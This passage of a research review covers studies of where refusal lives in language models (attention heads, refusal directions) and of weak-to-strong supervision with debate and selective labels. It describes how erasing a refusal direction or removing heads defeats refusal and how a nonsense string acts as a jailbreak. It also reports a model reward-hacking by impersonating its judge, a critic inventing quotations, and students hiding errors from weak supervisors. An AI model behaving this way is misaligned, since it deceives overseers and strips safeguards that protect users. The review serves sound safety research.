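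This explanation has a problem. A head affects the rest of the model only through its output, so shrinking that output to near zero should remove at least as much information as evening out the attention does. The extra damage from even attention must come from what the head adds. Its output is still at full strength but is now a blend of every token so far, which later layers weren't trained to handle. This wrong signal, rather than a missing one, may be why the refusals fail.

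This isn't proven, because the two methods seem to have selected different heads. Applying both methods to head 2-26 would test it directly. When Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each prompt, shrinking the heads' output did have some effect in Llama-2, with average rises of 0.22 and 0.30 on the two benchmarks.

Even a clean result would be weak evidence of where safety is stored, because a small disturbance in layer 2 passes through every later layer and can grow on the way. Disrupting a head could therefore stop refusal even if safety is stored elsewhere. The experiments show that refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat is fragile and depends on an early head working normally. Calling this head a "safety head" is a stronger claim, and the evidence for it comes from two models built on the same base model.

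### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues worked with hidden states instead of components. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through a chat model and, at a given layer and token position, subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} s(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} s(x).$$

Here $H$ and $B$ are the sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and $s(x)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$. They computed this at every layer, for each of the fixed tokens that follow the user's instruction. Then they tested the directions on further prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

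They tested the chosen direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Erasing the direction from their hidden states made them answer many of these, so refusal depends on it. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests, so it is enough to cause refusal. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

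The change was fairly specific to refusal. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about myths and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

This evidence is much broader than the head study's, and the two-way test is stronger than ablation alone. But one of the paper's results doesn't fit a single direction very well. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) but only 22.6% with its default one, so something else could apparently still sustain refusal.

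Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their caution was justified, because Zhao and colleagues later found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions.

### How heads and a direction fit together

A few heads and one direction aren't rival answers. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, the state's component along $r$ is a sum:

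$$r \cdot s = r \cdot s_0 + \sum_h r \cdot o_h + \sum_l r \cdot m_l,$$

where $s_0$ is the token's starting vector, $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward network in layer $l$. One direction can therefore control refusal while one head, or hundreds, contribute to it.

Arditi and colleagues used this sum to find the eight heads that contribute most to the direction in a small model, Qwen 1.8B. On an ordinary harmful prompt, these heads attended mainly to the instruction. When the prompt ended in a nonsense string that acts as a jailbreak, they attended to the string instead, and their contributions fell sharply. This suggests how a prompt can defeat refusal by affecting a few heads, though the evidence covers only one model and one string.

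The sum counts only direct contributions. An early head can matter a great deal without adding anything along $r$ if later components depend on its output. So head 2-26 could be important in Llama-2 and still be missing from a list of heads that write the refusal direction.

### More than one direction

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* challenges the word "single". Instead of averaging prompts, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for directions that control refusal with few side effects. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families they found whole cones of them. A cone contains every combination

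$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of $N$ basic directions at right angles to one another. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in the models they tested, and in the Qwen2.5 family larger models supported larger cones.

Two directions at right angles may still belong to one mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased one such direction, the other also weakened in later layers, because those layers mix the two. They therefore searched for directions that could each be erased without changing the others anywhere in the network. They found several, though each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together affected refusal more than erasing the single direction found by averaging.

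It seems that one direction is often enough to control refusal but isn't the only one that can. It is unclear how many of the others a model uses in practice, because a gradient search can find any direction that controls refusal, including ones that ordinary prompts might never affect. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially optimised prompts can suppress one of their independent directions, so prompts can affect at least that one. They also trained every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated with the averaged direction, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

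*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. It finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because a request is too vague. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, alongside other features that shape the style of each refusal.

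Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, about the changes that safety training makes to a model's weights. For five Llama and Qwen models, including Llama 2 7B, they extracted the main directions of weight change between the base model and its aligned version, then fine-tuned the aligned model on either maths problems or harmful replies. Both kinds of fine-tuning were more effective when they kept only the part of the new weight change along those directions than when they kept only the part along random directions. When they mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed the part along the main directions, harmfulness and maths ability fell together.

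This is a serious problem for any plan to preserve safety by protecting a region of the weights. It matters less for the findings of Arditi and colleagues, who studied hidden states. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping hidden states, but two groups can vary along the same main directions and still have different averages. $r$ requires only a difference in averages. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't test individual heads.

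### Other searches for the heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to a replication. It covers the same Llama-2 chat model, along with one Llama-3 and two Qwen models. Huang and colleagues scored each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction. In Llama-2, the top heads were consistently in layers 12 and 16, which they say differs from the early-layer heads Zhou found.

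Both studies may be right, since one measures direct contributions and the other measures all the effects of disabling a head. A useful experiment would disable head 2-26 and check whether the heads in layers 12 and 16 then contribute less.

"A few" also means different numbers of heads in different studies. Huang and colleagues silenced heads completely, and their examples of lost refusals involve 20 to 50 heads. This fits Zhou's finding that shrinking the output of up to five heads did almost nothing to Llama-2, and it suggests considerable redundancy among heads. With 200 heads silenced, one Qwen model began 46% of its replies by apologising that it wasn't sure what the user meant. Huang and colleagues attribute this to confusion, but a judge that looks for apologies would count these replies as safe.

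Other searches disagree about depth:

- *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) looked for heads that attend to an empty reasoning section before the answer. The most influential were in the lower layers, and removing them reduced refusal more than removing random heads did.
- *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads aligned with a direction common to both kinds of refusal. They were in the last fifth of the network in its Llama and Qwen models but spread over the early and middle layers in Gemma.
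- *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found a small share of heads in reasoning models that work against refusal. Huang's score ignores the sign of a head's contribution, so it could rank heads like these as critical to safety.

*SafeSeek*, which Zhenhong Zhou co-wrote, replaces the greedy search with one that learns an on-off switch for every component at once. Yu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In the Llama model, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons (individual units, here in the feed-forward networks) raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9%. Removing heads alone, 8.89% of them or about 90, raised it to 60.2% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 10 points. Removing neurons alone, 0.32% of them, raised it to 96.1% and lowered the score by about half as much. The neurons in that last test included units inside the attention layers, so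 the result doesn't rule out a role for attention, but whole heads look like a poor unit for describing where refusal happens in this model.

Yu and colleagues also kept a circuit of about 0.3% of the heads and 1.4% of the neurons, and removed everything else. The circuit gave no harmful answers, which they take as proof that it carries out refusal on its own. But the result doesn't prove this, because a network that could only apologise or produce nonsense would also give no harmful answers.

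*SafeSeek* supports the general claim that removing a small part of a model can end most refusals. It doesn't confirm the specific heads Zhou identified, because it studied different models and made no head-by-head comparison.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on too few heads, training might spread it across more of them. While training models on refusals to 256 harmful prompts, Huang and colleagues randomly switched off half the heads at each step so that refusal would not depend on a small group. They left every head on for harmless examples.

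Afterwards, harmful replies increased much more slowly as the researchers silenced more of the top-scoring heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Under one automated attack, the share of harmful replies fell from 71% to 0% in Llama-2, from 100% to about 1% in Llama-3 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen-2. Scores on general tests mostly changed by less than two points. The models refused harmless but alarming-sounding requests about as often as before, though Llama-2 was already refusing 79% of them.

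These gains are large, but they are measured against the original models. A fairer baseline would be models given the same extra training with every head left on, because Qi and colleagues also made models more resistant by training them on 256 harmful examples without turning any heads off.

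## Strengthening a weak supervisor with debate and selective labels

The refusal studies used requests that people can easily label as harmful or harmless. Lang's two papers are about training a model when many of the labels are wrong.

### A student that beats its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small teacher on true labels and a large student on the teacher's flawed ones. They also trained a second copy of the large model on true labels, to show the best accuracy it could reach. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three accuracies:

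$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model roughly at GPT-2's level. It did much worse on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which scores replies. This is discouraging because scoring replies is closer to real alignment training than the other tasks are.

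Why doesn't the student just copy its teacher's mistakes? Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a simplified model to work out how pre-training lets it do better. Let $w$ be the student's parameters, $v_*$ the parameters that would give the true answers and $L$ the student's error on the weak labels. Close enough to $v_*$,

$$\langle \nabla L(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \ge \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \varphi \lVert w - v_* \rVert.$$

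When the left side is positive, training pulls the student towards the truth. The constant $\mu$ measures the strength of that pull, and $\varphi$ measures the bias from the teacher's errors. The right side is positive as long as the student is further than $\varphi/\mu$ from $v_*$, so the student improves until it is about that close. This holds only if pre-training has already brought the student near enough to $v_*$. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of snapshots of real language models and found that students began to beat their teachers only after enough pre-training.

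In this account, a teacher with less bias lets the student get closer to the truth. Another option is to let the student disagree with its teacher. Burns and colleagues did this with a confidence loss, which trains the student towards

$$(1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}(x),$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's label and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the student's own current guess, rounded to 0 or 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the teacher's label is 0.3, a student that leans towards "yes" trains towards 0.65. With this loss, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap on language tasks.

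Burns and colleagues warn that their experiment may be too easy. The large model's pre-training text contains many human-level answers, while superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. Future models may also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 is at imitating the errors of a small model.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed helping the supervisor instead. Two AI systems, each trained to win, answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty should be the best strategy.

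Counting primes shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice gives a false total for the primes among the first $2^n$ numbers. She has to give a false count for at least one half of the range, and Bob points out which. They keep halving the range until, after about $n$ rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe goes far beyond what such a judge could solve alone. Real models don't play perfectly, so the proof is only an analogy.

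Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

### Training a weak teacher on debates

Lang and colleagues give the teacher debates to learn from. They prompt two copies of Qwen-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, to argue over whether a proposed answer is correct. One copy argues its assigned side, the other argues the opposite and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first copy replies.

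Four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B then train on questions with true labels and a debate transcript for each question. Each copy gets transcripts from a different random run. The four models label a new set of questions, and their averaged predictions become the training labels for a Qwen-14B student.

The procedure doesn't reward debaters for winning, so Irving's argument about trained debaters doesn't directly apply. In the paper's example, the debaters argue over whether electromagnets are used to lift scrap iron, and the one on the false side says they are too weak. Lang and colleagues write that the other debater convincingly exposes this, but its reply only repeats that electromagnets lift magnetic materials.

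They tested the method on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), common-sense reading questions (CosmosQA) and data on which chatbot replies people prefer (AnthropicHH). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Weak teacher | Plain fine-tuning | Student with debate | Ceiling | PGR, confidence loss | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 41.2 | 76.5 |
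| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 56.4 | 69.2 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 17.4 | 56.5 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 35.0 | 70.0 |

The PGR figures look much more impressive than the accuracies. On SciQ,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{92.6 - 90.0}{93.4 - 90.0} = \frac{2.6}{3.4} = 76.5\%,$$

but the student is only 1.1 points more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way. The whole gap is 3.4 points, so every tenth of a point adds about three points of PGR. Lang and colleagues give no error bars. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 92% would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, although comparing models on the same questions removes some of that noise.

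The AnthropicHH result should probably be ignored. Even the model trained on true labels scored 50.8%, about chance on a two-way task. The 70.0% is a share of a two-point gap between models that hadn't learned the task.

### How much of the gain comes from debate?

With one weak model instead of four, debate raises accuracy over plain fine-tuning by 0.2 points on SciQ (from 91.5% to 91.7%), BoolQ and CosmosQA, and not at all on AnthropicHH. Four models trained on the same transcripts do barely better than one. Most of the improvement appears only when the four models are trained on different transcripts.

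Lang and colleagues conclude that diverse arguments matter. They may be right, but averaging several different models often improves predictions anyway, and they didn't test an ensemble without debate. Training four teachers on different samples of the data would have provided a comparison that took little extra work.

They did test two one-sided methods in place of debate. In the first, a single model argues for a randomly chosen answer. In the second, it argues against the answer that the weak model prefers. Debate with four teachers beat both methods on every task, but it is unclear from the paper whether those methods also used four. If they used one, the fair comparison is with single-teacher debate, which led by 0 to 0.6 points.

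PGR also doesn't show which step improved, because Lang and colleagues measure it from the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen-7B and don't report how accurate the debate-trained teachers were. Debate may have helped the student generalize better from equally flawed labels, or it may simply have given the student better labels, which would also be useful.

Li and coauthors acknowledge that the gap between a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student is small, and that the method takes a lot of compute. They avoided much weaker teachers, such as GPT-2, because these can't make use of a debate. That is a worrying restriction for a method meant to help very weak supervisors.

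### An earlier attempt

Lang and colleagues say they are the first to show that combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise more capable AI) improves results on OpenAI's benchmarks. But Sang, Wang and colleagues had combined the two and tested debate on SciQ eleven months earlier, in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (February 2024), which Lang and colleagues don't cite.

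Debate didn't help in that study, where the student's accuracy went from 82.6% to 82.2%. A simpler method, in which the strong model gave the teacher background knowledge about each question, raised it to 84.8%, and averaging 11 runs of that method raised it to 85.1%. So the claim to be first doesn't hold as worded, though Lang and colleagues may have been the first to get a gain from debate in this setting.

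The contrast is informative because both studies used SciQ and Qwen models. Sang's teacher, a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model, had no training on the task or on debates. In one case it correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the subject of organic chemistry, then accepted it after reading a debate. Sang and colleagues suggest that debate may not suit factual questions. Lang's results suggest that a small model may instead need training before it can use a debate. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

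### Later tests of debate

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when debate improves a judge that has had no extra training. One copy of a strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a second copy chose whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the first copy defended its solution without a critic.

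The critic helped in three of five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points of macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally. One of the 14-point gains fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. For one of these judges, the share of correct verdicts that involved real checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

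*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of a useful criticism. A program was supposed to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, but it accepted impossible totals. The judge approved it after trying the sample inputs. The critic then pointed out that a tree with three nodes has a minimum total of 5, so the program should reject a total of 3. The judge checked this and changed its verdict.

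The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain, so rebuttals added nothing. Lang and colleagues tried debates of three to six turns and found that accuracy fell after three, but they didn't try fewer. A single criticism might have worked as well for less money. Elasky's condition may also explain why one debate-trained teacher gained so little, since Qwen-14B was only slightly better than Qwen-7B at these tasks. Elasky and colleagues caution that their test doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides, and five pairs is a small sample.

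A study from Google DeepMind is closer to Irving's original proposal because the debaters train to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the reward by earning favourable verdicts without solving the problems. For instance, it inserted comments that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When a critic trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed high.

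Kenton and colleagues report this as a PGR of 45%, measuring the gap from the model trained without a critic. Burns's definition measures it from the weak supervisor. The judge model solved 66.7% of the problems itself, and training on true answers gave 77.3%, so by Burns's definition the PGR would be about 76% with debate and 56% without it.

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that lies are easy to refute. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by swaying the judge with long criticisms, so the researchers had to limit its messages to 150 words or fewer. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge believed them. A rebuttal round helped in that case, unlike in Elasky's study. Debate seems able to make a weak judge more reliable, but only when the game is carefully controlled.

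### Using weak labels selectively

Lang's second paper instead lets the strong model's answers override its weak supervisor's labels. Lang and colleagues train a classifier called P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. They give Qwen-14B questions with known answers from ARC, a set of science questions, and record which ones it gets right. The classifier then learns to predict from a question whether Qwen-14B will answer it correctly.

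On a new task, the strong model's own answer becomes the training label wherever P(IK) is above 0.8. Elsewhere the teacher's label stays, but the method nudges it towards the labels of similar questions:

$$l_{\text{new}}(x) = 0.9\, l(x) + 0.1 \sum_j a_j\, l(x_j).$$

The weights $a_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for questions whose hidden states resemble that of $x$. The adjustment is small, so a label below about 0.44 can't rise above 0.5 even if every similar question has a label of 1.

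The table gives PGR, in percent, with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. Lang and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the confidence loss, but on every task at least one of their other baselines did better than the confidence loss.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Best baseline | Selective labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.8 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
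| CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 44.6 |

Selective labels beat the best baseline by about 10 points of PGR on SciQ and 8.5 on CosmosQA, or roughly one point of accuracy on each. On BoolQ the lead is 0.06 points of accuracy, effectively a tie. Picking the best baseline for each task after seeing the results is a little unfair to the new method, but no single baseline came second on all three. With GPT-2 as the teacher, selective labels still came first on every task, but PGR on BoolQ was only 14.9%.

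The method also has an advantage over the baselines because it trains on true answers from ARC. Lang and colleagues partly checked for this by training a version on ARC and the teacher's labels without replacing any of the labels. This version achieved about 75% of the full method's gain over plain fine-tuning on SciQ, 67% on BoolQ and 36% on CosmosQA. Selecting labels seems to help, but on SciQ and BoolQ most of the improvement may come from the extra training on ARC.

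### Does the model know what it knows?

The method needs P(IK) to work on tasks where nobody has the true answers. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 50%. Trained only on ARC, P(IK) scored 89.3% on SciQ and about 79% to 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It scored 63.6% on Winogrande, a harder common-sense test, and 47.7% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, which is slightly worse than guessing.

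Lang and colleagues call this decent generalization, which is fair for the easier tasks. But P(IK) failed on one of the two sets they chose as hard, and hard tasks are where people would need it. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached only 69.3%. They didn't test the full method on either hard set.

Another doubt is that the classifier may partly be detecting whether the proposed answer is right. Of the six published question-and-answer pairs, the three with high scores all have correct answers, such as "cancer" for the disease caused by unregulated cell division, and the three with low scores all have wrong ones, such as "acid snow" for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain. Six examples can't settle this, but reporting the classifier's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers would.

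Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, agree that strong students can learn their teachers' errors. They also warn that discarding bad labels can leave a poorer set of questions and hurt performance on hard questions. Lang's method avoids this by replacing labels and keeping every question. Shi's method improves both the labels and the questions, and reached a PGR of up to 100% on some models in maths tests.

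### High scores and hidden errors

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preference data. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

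The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain then vanished in production. Anthropic's technical account says the main bottleneck is now finding measures that AI systems doing research can improve without overfitting to them. That warning applies to human researchers too, and PGR on a few small benchmarks is easy to overfit to.

PGR also can't show which questions the student still gets wrong. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, studied whether a student's errors gather where its teacher can't notice them. They trained students to prefer harmless replies, first alone and then with a conflicting goal, such as being helpful. Some answers that had been right became wrong. Their deception score is the share of these lost answers that the strong model knew and the weak teacher didn't:

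$$\text{DS} = \frac{|\text{lost answers known only to the strong model}|}{|\text{all lost answers}|}.$$

A model counts as knowing an answer if its confidence is above 0.75. Such losses appeared in almost all the experiments, and the score rose as the gap between teacher and student grew. Training through a model of intermediate size helped only a little.

"Deception" is a strong word for this, since the score measures where errors fall, not whether the student intends to mislead. A more capable student also knows more that its teacher doesn't, so the score might rise with the capability gap between them even if errors fell at random. These errors are still a practical problem because the supervisor can't see them to correct them.

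Lang and colleagues cite this work and concede that P(IK) might not be fully robust. Their method may be especially vulnerable because it removes the teacher's label wherever the strong model seems confident, including on questions that only the strong model can answer. If the strong model's own answers there are wrong or misaligned, training will reinforce them.
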